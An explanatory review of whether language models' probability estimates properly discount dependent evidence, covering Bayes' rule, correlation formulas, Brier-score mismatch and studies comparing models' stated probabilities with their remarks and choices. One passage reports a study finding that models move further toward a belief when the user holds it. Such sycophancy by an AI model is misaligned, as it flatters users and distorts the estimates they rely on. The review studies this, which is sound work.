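# Do language models' probability estimates follow what they say about dependent evidence?

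## What should dependence between pieces of evidence do to a probability?

Two pieces of evidence are dependent when they share a source of error, so if one is misleading, the other is more likely to be misleading too. Examples are two newspaper articles based on the same press release, or two blood tests on one contaminated sample. Together, dependent pieces usually tell a reader less than the same number of independent pieces would. Statisticians and researchers who study expert judgement have long asked how much less. The question now also applies to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, because people give these models search results, witness statements or other models' answers and ask how probable a claim is.

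Suppose a user pastes in three reports that a factory will close and asks for the probability that it will. The model correctly replies that all three reports repeat one local source, but then gives the probability that would be right if three people had found out about the closure separately. This error is called over-counting, which means giving dependent evidence more weight than it deserves. Double counting is the special case of treating a plain copy as new evidence.

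To judge whether a probability estimate is consistent with a remark about dependent evidence, we first have to work out what probability the remark implies. Probability theory gives an answer, but it is more complicated than "count the source once".

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior is the probability a reader gives a claim before seeing a report. A single report changes that probability through its likelihood ratio, which is the report's probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a reporter is right 65% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, then a "yes" has probability 0.65 when the claim is true and 0.35 when it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86.

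Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are p/(1−p), so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 and a probability of 75% means odds of 3. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior is the probability after the evidence. With a prior of 50%, one "yes" raises the odds from 1 to 1.86, which is a posterior of 65%.

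A second report has its own likelihood ratio, and the two ratios multiply if the reports are conditionally independent. This means that if someone already knew whether the claim was true, hearing one report would not help them predict the other. Conditionally independent reports can still often agree, because competent reporters track the same fact, and that agreement is what makes a second report valuable. Reports are dependent when they tend to be right or wrong together even after we account for whether the claim is true.

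Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. On the log-odds scale, the logarithm of p/(1−p), each independent "yes" from a 65% reporter adds 0.619 and each "no" subtracts 0.619. The evidence weight of a set of reports is the distance it moves the log-odds divided by 0.619, which is the number of agreeing independent reports that would have had the same effect. Three independent reports that agree have a weight of 3, while one report and two photocopies of it have a weight of 1.

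A large error in the weight given to evidence can look small in percentages. From a prior of 50%, treating three copies of a report as three independent reports gives 86.5% when the correct answer is 65%, a gap of more than 21 points. From a prior of 95%, the same mistake gives 99.2% when the correct answer is 97.2%, a gap of only two points. In both cases, the evidence gets three times its correct weight.

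### Three reports from one source

Most real cases lie somewhere between copies and fully independent reports. Suppose three journalists each speak to the same local official about the factory. The official may be wrong, which would affect all three reports, and each journalist may also misunderstand the official, which would affect only that journalist's report.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, describe this middle ground with a two-stage process, on which they also built an experiment with language models. In the first stage the source forms a view, which is right with probability a. In the second, each report passes that view on, and with probability e it flips the view to its opposite. The flips are independent of one another. A report is therefore right in two ways, by faithfully repeating a source that is right or by garbling one that is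 wrong, and its reliability is

a(1−e) + (1−a)e

If that reliability stays at 0.65 and the correlation between two reports' being right is 0.3, the probability that both are right is 0.65² + 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.4908. Under the two-stage process, the same probability is a(1−e)² + (1−a)e². Setting the two equal while keeping the reliability at 0.65 gives a = 0.749 and e = 0.1988. The source is therefore right about three times in four, and each report garbles what the source says about one time in five.

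Now all three reports say "yes". If the claim is true, either the source was right and all three reports repeated it faithfully, or the source was wrong and all three flipped it:

0.749 × 0.8012³ + 0.251 × 0.1988³ = 0.3872

If the claim is false, the two chances for the source change places:

0.251 × 0.8012³ + 0.749 × 0.1988³ = 0.1350

The likelihood ratio is 0.3872/0.1350, about 2.87, which raises a prior of 50% to a probability of 74.1%. This is the exact posterior, the only answer Bayes' rule allows someone who knows the whole process behind the reports. Together, the three reports add 1.702 to the log-odds.

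Most of the increase comes early. The first report raises the probability to 65%, the second to 72% and the third to 74.1%. A hundred more reports in agreement could not raise it above 74.9%, because they can only show what the source believes, and the source is right only 74.9% of the time.

The table below shows the results of the same calculation at other correlations. The last column uses a different model of error, which applies when the reports are numbers.

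| Correlation between reports | Probability after three agreeing reports (prior 50%) | Evidence weight, yes-or-no reports | Evidence weight, normally distributed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 86.5% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 74.1% | 1.702 | 1.875 |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 1.274 | 1.364 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 65.0% | 1 | 1 |

People find this kind of discount hard to apply even when the shared source is obvious. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2019), in *Shared Evidence*, asked 196 participants to diagnose a disease from laboratory technicians' reports. A cell sample showed the right sign 90% of the time, and a technician read a sample correctly 80% of the time. Given these rates, two positive readings of the same sample should raise a prior of 50% to about 85%, and positive readings of two separate samples should raise it to 89%. Participants' estimates did not differ according to whether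 the second technician had read the same sample or a new one. The difference they missed was small, under four points, but the statistical test favoured no sensitivity over weak sensitivity.

### The discount for normally distributed errors

Many sources give a number, such as a sales forecast or a temperature, and for these there is a well-known formula. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Their main case was errors that follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, restate the result for experts who all correlate with one another to the same degree ρ. In that case k experts are worth

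k/[1+(k−1)ρ]

independent ones. Three experts at a correlation of 0.3 are worth 3/1.6, or 1.875.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, derives the formula from a setup much like the two-stage process. Each report contains the source's error, with variance σ², and its own error, with variance ν². Averaging k reports from the source reduces the second variance to ν²/k but leaves the first unchanged, so the precision of the average (one divided by its error variance) is 1/(σ² + ν²/k). Dividing this by the precision of a single report, 1/(σ² + ν²), and writing ρ for the source's share of the total variance gives the expression above. The expression never exceeds 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.3, any number of reports from one source is worth at most 3.33 independent reports.

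The two models give the same weight at correlations of 0 and 1 but differ in between, because the correlation means something different in each. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports weigh as much as 1.875 independent reports in the normal model and 1.702 in the yes-or-no model. In the normal model, ρ is a share of variance, and the discount is the same whatever the reports show. In the yes-or-no model, the weight depends on the pattern, and three reports that split two to one weigh exactly one report at any correlation below 1. The maximum weight also differs. At a correlation of 0.3, agreeing reports can never weigh more than about 1.77 reports in the yes-or-no model, compared with 3.33 in the normal model. The choice of model hardly matters for three reports, since the two weights give probabilities about two points apart, but it matters a great deal for thirty.

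Correlations between real forecasts can be high. Broomell and Budescu describe thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine whose forecasts of the number of advertising pages it would sell had a mean correlation of 0.60. If their errors correlated as strongly, the thirteen forecasts together were about as informative as 1.6 independent ones. The formula applies only to correlation between errors, and forecasts also correlate when they are all accurate.

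Reports can err together because they share a reader as well as a source. Bara had a small language model repeatedly read short memos about the revenue of invented companies. The memo's own error made up 33% of the variance of a report, and the model's misreadings of the same memo had a correlation of 0.719 with each other. Together these figures put the correlation between two readings of one memo near 0.81, so by the formula, 32 readings are worth about 1.2 independent reports. Accounting for the shared memo but not the shared reader would give 2.8.

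### What "these reports share a source" leaves open

The sentence "these reports share a source" is true of every row of the table, from the first row to the copies in the last. In the first row, the two-stage process has a source that is always right and reports that go wrong separately, as when three people count the ballots from one box. If the box itself is sound, a second count is worth as much as any independent check, even though both counts use the same ballots. The sentence is therefore compatible with any probability from 65% to 86.5%, and a model that states it has not yet committed to a number.

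Bara proves a version of this point. If two reports that are each right 70% of the time both say "yes", and the prior is 50%, the right probability of "yes" is 70% when the second report copies the first and 84.5% when the two are independent. A rule that uses only the reports and their reliability gives the same answer in both cases, so it is off by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of them. Knowing that the reports share an origin rules out some possibilities but doesn't establish how strongly they depend on each other, and Bara warns against treating a record of origins as a set of weights.

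A stronger statement does determine the probability. If the second report is a copy or rewording of the first and its writer consulted nothing else, it adds no information for someone who has read the first, so the probability should not change. Any increase would be over-counting. But a new report from the same source usually justifies some increase, and a reader who insists on counting the source once will discard evidence. At a correlation of 0.3, that reader stops at 65% when the evidence supports 74.1%.

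Separate origins don't guarantee independence either. Two datasets can sample the same unusual population, Bara notes, and two documents can rest on a third that nobody recorded. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) point out in *The problem of dependency* that the same correlation can have different causes. Two doctors may agree because they looked at the same test results, trained at the same school or because one told the other. These causes can produce the same set of reports and still call for different conclusions when the next report arrives.

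### When dependence adds support

Dependence can add weight to evidence as well as take it away. In an example from psychology, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018, *Integrating dependent evidence*) imagine two experts, Bailey and Campbell, who investigate whether sabotage caused a plane crash. The prior probability of sabotage is 50%, and each expert working alone is wrong 20% of the time. In one version, Bailey sees Campbell's report before writing her own. A correct report halves her error rate to 10%, and a mistaken one doubles it to 40%.

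Suppose only Bailey's report has arrived, and she concludes that it was sabotage. If she had worked alone, the probability of sabotage would be 80%. But she saw Campbell's report, so her chance of being right is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84%, and the probability of sabotage is also 84%. The probability is higher because her report reflects some of Campbell's information.

Then Campbell's report of no sabotage arrives. If the two experts were independent and equally reliable, their reports would cancel out and leave the probability at 50%. With the dependence it is 60%, because Bailey had read Campbell's denial and still reported sabotage, which she would rarely do if the denial were correct. The usual discount for dependence applies only when the two experts agree, giving 90% instead of the 94% for independent experts.

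The example's result depends on those particular error rates. Pilditch and colleagues say it is an open question how much seeing another report should change an expert's reliability, and the advantage would vanish if Bailey merely copied Campbell. They therefore asked their 200 participants to estimate Bailey's error rates themselves and worked out what each person's estimates implied. When only one report had arrived, or the reports conflicted, participants picked the scenario their own estimates favoured about a third of the time, no better than guessing among the three possible answers. Most of the errors came from a general preference for independent evidence. A later paper, *Dependencies in evidential reports* (Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues, 2020), proves mathematically that advantages like the one in the example exist when reports are incomplete or contradictory.

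*The problem of dependency* gives another example, taken from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. If nobody is sure that the instruments work, two positive results from one instrument can confirm a hypothesis more strongly than one positive result from each of two instruments. Suppose each instrument has a 20% chance of being perfect and otherwise shows a positive at random one time in five. From a prior of 50%, two positives from the same instrument raise the probability to 88%, while one positive from each of two instruments raises it to 84%. A broken instrument seldom produces two positives in a row, so the second positive is also evidence that the instrument works. When the instruments have known, ordinary reliability, the usual preference for varied evidence applies.

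In the formula for normal errors, dependence can also increase the value of the evidence. If ρ is negative, so that one source tends to err high when another errs low, the denominator falls below 1 and the sources are worth more than the same number of independent ones. Reports that repeat a common origin rarely behave like this. They tend to err in the same direction, and when such reports also agree with one another, we should expect the discount.

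### Calibration and the Brier score

Outside worked examples, nobody knows the exact posterior, so researchers judge probabilities by outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Over-counting dependent evidence makes a forecaster overconfident. For example, among many claims that each have a prior of 50% and three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3, about 74% will turn out true, but a forecaster who over-counts the reports will give each claim 86.5%.

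Treating dependent reports as independent causes more error as the number of reports grows. Bara pooled a language model's revenue readings with a formula that assumed independence, and computed intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. The intervals contained it 94% of the time with one reading per company, but only 26% of the time with 32 readings of the same memo. The error came from the pooling formula, since the model gave only the readings and no probability.

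A forecaster can be well calibrated without using the evidence. If half the claims are true, someone who ignores every report and always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated, but their answers don't help distinguish true claims from false ones. The Brier score can separate this forecaster from one who uses the evidence well. It is the average, over many claims, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

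The expected score has two parts, as Shao and colleagues set out. If b is the exact posterior and q the stated probability, it equals

b(1−b) + (q−b)²

The first part is uncertainty that no forecaster could remove. The second, the mismatch, is the penalty for stating anything other than the exact posterior. For three agreeing reports at a correlation of 0.3, the unavoidable part is 0.192. Answering 86.5%, as if the reports were independent, adds 0.015, and answering 65%, as if they were copies, adds 0.008. These penalties are small compared with the random variation in individual outcomes. It would take about two hundred such questions with known answers to distinguish the penalty for over-counting from chance by two standard errors, but a researcher who knows how the reports arose can detect over-counting in a single reply.

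## How can a probability be checked against what the model said?

A model's remark about its sources can contradict its probability only if the remark rules out some probabilities. Remarks range from ruling out almost none to ruling out all but one. In the standard example, a claim has a prior of 50% and three reports support it, each right 65% of the time. The claim's probability is then 65% if the reports are copies of one another and 86.5% if they are independent.

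### What each statement implies

| What the model states about the three reports | Probability this implies | Does 65% fit? | Does 74.1% fit? | Does 86.5% fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They share a source | 65% to 86.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They overlap, so one error can spoil several of them | At least 65%, below 86.5% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Their errors have a correlation of 0.3 | 74.1% | No | Yes | No |
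| Two of them are copies of the third | 65% | Yes | No | No |
| They are independent | 86.5% | No | No | Yes |

A statement that three reports overlap implies only that together they should count for less than three independent reports and at least as much as one. This test is lenient, since an answer of 85% passes while giving the three reports the weight of 2.8 independent ones. The limits also hold only when the reports agree and their reliability is known. A two-to-one split has the net weight of one report whether or not the reports overlap, so researchers need agreeing reports to detect a discount.

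The statement "This is a copy" is much stricter. If a model gives 70% after one report, it should still give 70% after any number of copies, and a researcher can check this without knowing why the model chose 70%. A stated correlation is stricter still, because together with an assumption about how the errors arise, it gives an exact probability for the whole set. The 74.1% in the table assumes the two-stage process, while the formula for normally distributed errors would give 76.1%.

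Most of these verdicts also depend on the prior and the reliability of the reports. If these aren't specified, a model can say that three reports are copies and answer 86.5% without contradicting itself, because it may think the one original report is right 86.5% of the time. Researchers avoid this problem by putting the figures in the prompt. The prompts in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), for example, include a source's accuracy on earlier forecasts, which is either 95% or 55%. Alternatively, researchers can compare two answers from the same model, so that its unstated assumptions affect both.

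Vague wording weakens the test in the same way. In one follow-up experiment, Shao and colleagues kept the prior and the reliability in the prompt but replaced the parameters of the two-stage process with one of four ordered verbal levels of dependence. The model can't calculate the exact posterior from this prompt, so a different answer doesn't prove that it made an error. Its answers for agreeing reports should still be lower when the wording describes stronger dependence.

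### Where the statement stands

Experiments put the statement about dependence in three different places, and the place determines what a contradiction means.

Researchers can ask the model a recognition question, namely which reports share a source, in a separate conversation from the one that produces the estimate. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) used this design for medical evidence. In one request, the model gets a report of a clinical trial and two further publications, and picks the one that comes from an independent trial. In another request, with no memory of the first, it judges a medical claim after one of those publications is added to the evidence. A right answer to the recognition question shows that the model can find the shared origin when asked, but not that it took the origin into account when it judged the claim, where nobody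 mentioned it. The recognition question is also easier than noticing a shared trial unprompted, because it gives the model a hint and only two candidates to choose from.

In a prompt note, the user supplies the statement. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gives an example in which a note under a set of news reports explains that they all reprint one wire story. Since the model has made no claim of its own, a high answer after such a note means that it failed to apply the information, or perhaps that the note didn't convince it. A good answer doesn't show that the model would have found the shared origin without the note. Notes can also either inform or instruct. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to use only each source's earliest report, and also a note explaining that copies add nothing while new reports from one source add an amount that depends on how they arose. A model can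 follow the instruction mechanically, but with the note it has to work out how much weight to give the new reports.

The statement about dependence can also appear in the same reply as the probability. If a model writes that two reports are copies of a third and then concludes 86.5% in the standard example, it contradicts itself, and a difference between prompts can't be the reason. But the reply doesn't show whether the reasoning produced the number. A model writes its text in order, so only reasoning written before the number can influence it, and even that may have no effect. A model may also discount a copy without mentioning it, so silence about copying is weak evidence that the model ignored it.

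A researcher can combine these designs by pasting the model's own answer to the recognition question into the prompt that asks for the estimate. Krishna and colleagues included correct information about the trials in some prompts, but they point out that testing the effect of a model's own answer would need a separate two-stage experiment.

### The change between matched prompts

The simplest measure needs no exact posterior. A researcher writes two prompts that differ only in whether the reports have a shared source or separate sources, and subtracts one answer from the other on the log-odds scale:

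change = logit(q for separate sources) − logit(q for a shared source)

Suppose a model answers 80% for three separate sources and 70% for one report with two copies. The log-odds fall by 0.539, which is 0.87 times the weight of one independent report. They should fall by the weight of two reports, so the model discounts the copies by less than half the correct amount. When the correct size is unknown, a drop shows only that the model responds to where the reports came from.

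Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, applied matched prompts to 13 models, but recorded choices instead of probabilities. Each of their 500 scenarios has two candidate answers, A and B, and conflicting sources. One comparison sets two speakers who repeat the same original observation against two speakers with separate observations. The measure is a difference in shares:

Δ = Pr(model chooses B in one version) − Pr(model chooses B in the other)

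The share of choices for B can stay the same even when a model discounts evidence. A model that correctly lowers its probability for B from 86.5% to 65% may still choose B every time, which gives a Δ of zero. Near 50%, however, a shift of two or three points in the underlying probability can reverse every choice. Zhang and colleagues treat Δ as a measure of influence and don't mark these choices right or wrong, because the conflicting evidence has no single correct answer.

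Matched prompts can also mislead because the words "shared source" might make a model's estimates more cautious in general, even when the evidence deserves full weight. The resulting drop in probability would look like a discount for dependence.

### The fitted evidence weight

Shao and colleagues separate a proper discount from general caution by using patterns of reports that should respond differently. In their main experiment, each question has two sources with three reports each. They fit the model's answers to the equation

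logit q ≈ α logit π + logit r × (w₃U + w₂S)

where π is the prior and r is the reliability of a single report. U is the number of sources whose three reports all support the claim, minus the number whose reports all deny it. S is the same difference for sources that split two to one. The fitted w₃ is then the weight the model gives to an agreeing source, in units of one independent report, and w₂ is the weight it gives to a split source. The coefficient α shows how much of the prior the model keeps.

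In the exact posterior, α and w₂ are both 1, and only w₃ depends on the correlation. Suppose the prior is 50% and the correlation is 0.3. One source gives three reports in favour, and another gives two in favour and one against. The total weight is then 1.702 + 1 = 2.702, which gives a probability of 84.2%. A model that treated all six reports as independent would reach a weight of 4 and answer 92.2%.

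A generally cautious model lowers both weights, while a model that handles dependence correctly lowers only w₃ as the correlation rises. Shao and colleagues turn this difference into a single number:

D = w₃(0.3) × w₂(0.6) − w₃(0.6) × w₂(0.3)

The figures in brackets are correlations. If a model ignores the correlation, or shrinks both weights by the same factor when the correlation rises, the two products are equal and D is zero. For the exact posterior, D is 1.702 − 1.274, or 0.428.

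The fitted weights describe a model well only if it combines reports in roughly this additive way. If the model's answers are erratic, the weights are a rough average, so the size of the errors around the fit also matters. Answers of 0% and 100% need special treatment because their log-odds are infinite. Shao and colleagues treat any answer below 0.1% as 0.1% and any answer above 99.9% as 99.9%.

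### Mismatch and the excess Brier score

The mismatch between a stated probability q and the exact posterior b, (q − b)², is the avoidable part of the expected Brier score, and the reason takes one line of algebra. If the claim is true, which has probability b, the score is (1 − q)². If it is false, the score is q². The expected score is therefore

b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q² = b − 2bq + q² = b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

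The term b(1 − b) doesn't contain q, so no answer can reduce it. The derivation assumes that the model's answer carries no information about the truth beyond what the prompt contains. This assumption holds when a program draws the truth at random and never shows it to the model.

Because the mismatch is squared, it doesn't show whether an answer is too high or too low. When three agreeing reports have an exact posterior of 74.1%, answers of 86.5% and 61.7% have the same mismatch, though the higher one over-counts the reports and the lower one gives all three together less weight than a single report. The mismatch is also small near 0% and 100%, even when the evidence weight is badly wrong. The fitted weight is therefore better for diagnosing over-counting, while the mismatch measures how much the error matters to someone who relies on the number.

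Shao and colleagues test whether a note or an instruction helps by subtracting the mismatch with it from the mismatch without it on the same questions. They call the average difference the paired gain. The unavoidable term in the Brier score is the same for both answers, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference in Brier scores therefore estimates the paired gain on real questions with known outcomes, where nobody can calculate b.

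### Checking a model against its own numbers

When nobody knows the exact posterior, the model can supply the ingredients of Bayes' rule itself. A researcher asks for the prior, for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and for its probability if the claim is false. The posterior that follows is

P*(X|E) = P(E|X)P(X) / [P(E|X)P(X) + P(E|not X)(1 − P(X))]

where X is the claim and E the evidence. The researcher then compares P* with the posterior the model actually gives. This tests whether the model's numbers are coherent, which means that they fit together, and all of them can be wrong about the world.

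Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, ran this kind of check without asking for any numbers. They read the likelihood that a model assigned to particular words. In one example, the model continues a conversation about literature, and the competing hypotheses are that the speaker's favourite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The evidence is a remark that the speaker prefers reading social observers. For two hypotheses c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, the two quantities are

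expected change = log[P(x|c₁)/P(x|c₂)]

observed change = log[P(c₁|x)/P(c₂|x)] − log[P(c₁)/P(c₂)]

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed changes, calculated here over 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and earlier conversation. It was 0.477 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters and 0.743 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.77 billion. Across five model families, it rose with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906).

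But a correlation doesn't measure scale. A model whose changes are always half as large as they should be, or three times as large, still gets a perfect coefficient of 1. The slope of observed against expected changes does measure scale, and it was below 1 for every model tested. Even the larger Qwen model had a slope of only 0.482. Imran and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect the reason is that the evidence phrases were much less likely as text than the names of the hypotheses. Random error in the measured likelihoods would also flatten the slope. The study covers only models without the later training that produces a chat assistant, so it provides little evidence about the percentages such an assistant states.

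*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stated percentages with P* to separate sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, from a reasonable response to evidence. Six models, from Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters to Claude Haiku 4.5, gave priors, likelihoods and posteriors as they forecast how conversations would end, judged whether actions were moral and judged whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. When the models were asked directly for a percentage and the prompt contained no outside opinion, the root mean square gap between the posterior and P* ranged from 0.197 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.454 for Mistral 7B, or about 20 to 45 percentage points.

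These gaps probably include a good deal of noise, because small changes in the stated likelihoods can move P* a lot. With a prior of 50%, likelihoods of 5% and 2% give a P* of 71.4%, while 5% and 3% give 62.5%, so a one-point rounding difference changes P* by about nine points.

*BASIL* also compares two matched prompts, one adding that a named third party believes the outcome will occur and the other attributing the same belief to the user. If the two opinions are equally informative, the answers should be the same. All six models moved further towards the belief when it was the user's. The average extra shift in log-odds was 0.069 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.163 for the smallest Llama model, enough to move an answer of 50% to 51.7% and 76.2% respectively. P* leaves the opinion out, so a model that sensibly treated it as weak evidence would seem to have made an error when compared with P*.

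The user's opinion tended to widen the gap from P* when a model had already moved too far, and to narrow it when the model had moved too little. Atwell and colleagues describe the narrowing as being right for the wrong reason, and the same can happen with dependent evidence. In the standard example, a model that gives every report a third of its proper weight and counts three copies as three reports will answer exactly 65%, because the two errors cancel. If it were given only one report, it would answer about 55%, which would reveal the errors.

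Both studies test the response to a single piece of evidence. To extend the check to dependent reports, a researcher could ask the model how probable the second report is once the first has appeared, both if the claim is true and if it is false. For a copy, the two probabilities are equal and the odds shouldn't move. In the two-stage process at a correlation of 0.3, a second "yes" has probability 0.755 if the claim is true and 0.545 if it is false, so it multiplies the odds by 1.385, compared with 1.857 for an independent report. Suppose a model answered 77.5% after two reports, which is the figure for independent ones. If it had stated the correct likelihoods for the dependent report, the error would be in failing to apply them. If it had stated the likelihoods of an independent report, its answer would be consistent with them, and the error would be in treating the sources as independent.

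### Testing whether the statement predicts the weighting

A correct statement predicts a well-weighted probability if such probabilities are more common when the model's statement is correct than when it is wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about reports with a shared source, along with a recognition question for each, with the following results.

| | Probability well weighted | Probability over-counts |
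|---|---|---|
| Recognition answer right | 45 | 15 |
| Recognition answer wrong | 10 | 30 |

In this invented example, the model weights the reports well in 75% of the cases where it recognises the shared source and in 25% of the others, so recognition is a useful predictor of good weighting. If the model had recognised all 100 shared sources, the bottom row would be empty and there would be nothing to compare the top row with.

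This happened with GPT-5.5 in Krishna and colleagues' experiment. For each of three sets of trials, it identified the independent publication in all ten attempts, then marked another report from the same trial as independent support in all five separate judgements. So a model can recognise a shared origin and still over-credit it. But because neither recognition nor over-crediting varied, the experiment can't show whether recognition makes over-crediting less likely. Krishna and colleagues' main comparison also leaves out sets that a model failed to recognise reliably, so the bottom row is empty by design. Their outcome is a yes-or-no mark for independent support, which doesn't measure how far a probability moved.

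Zhang and colleagues also found near-perfect recognition across models when they tested the use of a source's past record. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, and GPT-6 Sol did so every time. When the researchers swapped the two sources' records, Qwen's choices changed by 0.0 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by 100. The half-point difference in recognition can't explain the 100-point difference in how much their choices changed.

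Harder questions that require the model to infer the shared source from details would produce more wrong recognition answers. Comparing strong models with weak ones would too, but a strong model may be better at both tasks for unrelated reasons. It is safer to compare answers from one model on questions of similar difficulty. Repeating the same question adds little. Krishna and colleagues treat repeated answers as a check on stability and count each set of trials as one case, which leaves three cases for the result above.

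The test also needs questions with separate sources, because a model that calls every pair of reports dependent will recognise every shared source. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) points out that mistaking a repeated report for a new observation can count evidence twice, while the opposite mistake can discard evidence. If a model's wrong statements affect its probability estimates, they should push them up in some cases and down in others, so an average over both could hide the connection.

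### Does a stated probability express a belief?

All of these checks treat the number as the model's estimate, but it might instead be a phrase that sounds appropriate and has little to do with how the model would act. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing stated probabilities with choices. The researchers gave descriptions of patients to Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 (at minimal and high reasoning effort). The tasks concerned structural heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In one conversation the model stated the probability of the condition, and in a separate one it chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

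In their main test, Yamin and colleagues check whether the stated probability contains everything the model has worked out about the patient's condition. If it does, then once the probability is known, whether the patient is actually ill shouldn't help predict the model's choice. For example, if a model assigns 30% to a group of patients but diagnoses the ill ones more often than the healthy ones, its choices reflect information that the 30% leaves out. They found this dependence between choice and true condition in all 16 combinations of model and task.

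The size of this effect is less certain. Knowing the truth improved predictions of the choice by 23% for DeepSeek R1 on fever, but hardly at all for several other combinations of model and task. For Llama on crying, the dependence was the strongest in the study by one statistical method, but in the prediction test the improvement was only 0.6%, which could be due to chance. Part of the effect may also come from case details that directly influence the choice. After Yamin and colleagues allowed for those details, the truth still improved predictions significantly in 12 of the 16 combinations.

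Other tests gave more support to the stated probabilities. A model should choose "yes" over "no" more often as its stated probability rises. This held in almost every case, with a clear exception for Llama on diabetes. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort showed no significant violation in any comparison, including those that involved deferring.

The models did worse when Yamin and colleagues checked the probabilities against one another. For example, if 60% of similar patients are under 50 and have a 20% risk, and the rest have a 40% risk, the risk for a patient of unknown age should be 28%. The language models usually missed such averages by much more than a simple statistical model trained on the data did. Models whose choices fitted their probabilities well weren't reliably better at this, so the two kinds of consistency seem to be separate.

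These tests can rule out that a number is the belief of a rational decision-maker, but they can't confirm it. Yamin and colleagues note that an agent picking both its actions and its probabilities at random would pass their main test. Atwell and colleagues avoid the problem by treating stated probabilities as "behavioral commitments" and making no claim about the model's inner state. By that standard, a model that says "these are copies" and gives 86.5% in the standard example is inconsistent. It may still have registered the shared source, since it might discount the copies when it has to choose. A result about choices, such as Zhang and colleagues', therefore can't substitute for one about stated probabilities.

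## Do models that recognise a shared source discount it?

Psychologists asked people separate questions about how the sources relate and about the probability before researchers did the same with language models. People's two answers are often inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues drew on this tradition when they separated identifying a feature of the evidence from giving it weight.

### People who notice dependence

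Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024), in *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, gave 80 participants two short cases, one about a possible tumour and one about a criminal suspect. In both cases the prior was 10%, and two investigators in turn reported that the tumour was present or the suspect was guilty. One investigator was senior and right 95% of the time, and the other was a novice and right 80% of the time. In one case the second investigator had read the first report before starting work, and in the other he hadn't. Participants estimated the probability at the start and after each report. The researchers asked only afterwards how far the second report depended on the first, on a scale from 0 to 100.

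Participants answered that question sensibly. Their ratings averaged 46.3 when the second investigator had read the earlier report and 11.2 when he hadn't, and the gap was wider when a novice had read a senior's report. But their final probabilities averaged 84.2% and 86.7% respectively, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

For two independent reports, Bayes' rule gives 89.4%. The dependent case has no exact answer, because the scenario doesn't specify how heavily the second investigator relied on the first. If a novice repeated the senior's conclusion 46% of the time and otherwise worked alone, the answer would be about 77%. Strittmatter and colleagues expected little or no discount when a senior had read a novice's report, but they found no reliable discount in either group.

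The researchers also asked participants for the likelihoods, such as how probable the second doctor's positive report would be if the first doctor had wrongly reported a tumour. The posteriors calculated from these answers showed no effect of dependence either. Participants seemed to think the first report would influence the second investigator even when he hadn't seen it, perhaps because they inferred a connection from the questions. Their likelihoods therefore contradicted their ratings of dependence.

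In a partial exception, participants who rated the dependence as stronger changed their probability less after the second report (r = −0.205). This suggests that they treated the evidence as more redundant, but the ratings account for only about 4% of the variation, and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis. The order of the experts may explain some of the correlation. When the senior reported first, participants gave higher dependence ratings, and their probability was already high, so the novice's report had less room to raise it.

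Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025), in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, found a similar gap among 465 people who read about a warehouse fire. After one investigator had blamed arson, participants chose whether to hear from someone who had read his report or from someone who hadn't. They generally preferred the independent investigator. They then read reports from both, and their estimates didn't depend on which of the two had seen the first report. This null result is weak evidence, because everyone read both reports and had to imagine having seen only one. The sample question printed in the paper also describes the supposedly independent investigator as having read the first report. If participants saw that wording, the comparison was invalid.

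An economics experiment shows more clearly where people go wrong. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid participants to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased signal. One group saw the four signals. Another saw A's signal and the averages of A with B, A with C, and A with D. Simple arithmetic recovers the original signals, so both groups had the same information and should have given the same estimates.

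In one round the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best estimate was their average, 7.75. The group with overlapping messages saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88 because every message includes A's signal of 12. Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant on a scale where 0 is the best estimate and 1 is the naive average. The median was 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 with separate signals, with 47 participants in each group. In this round, a score of 0.68 corresponds to an estimate of about 9.2. Most participants scored near 0 or near 1.

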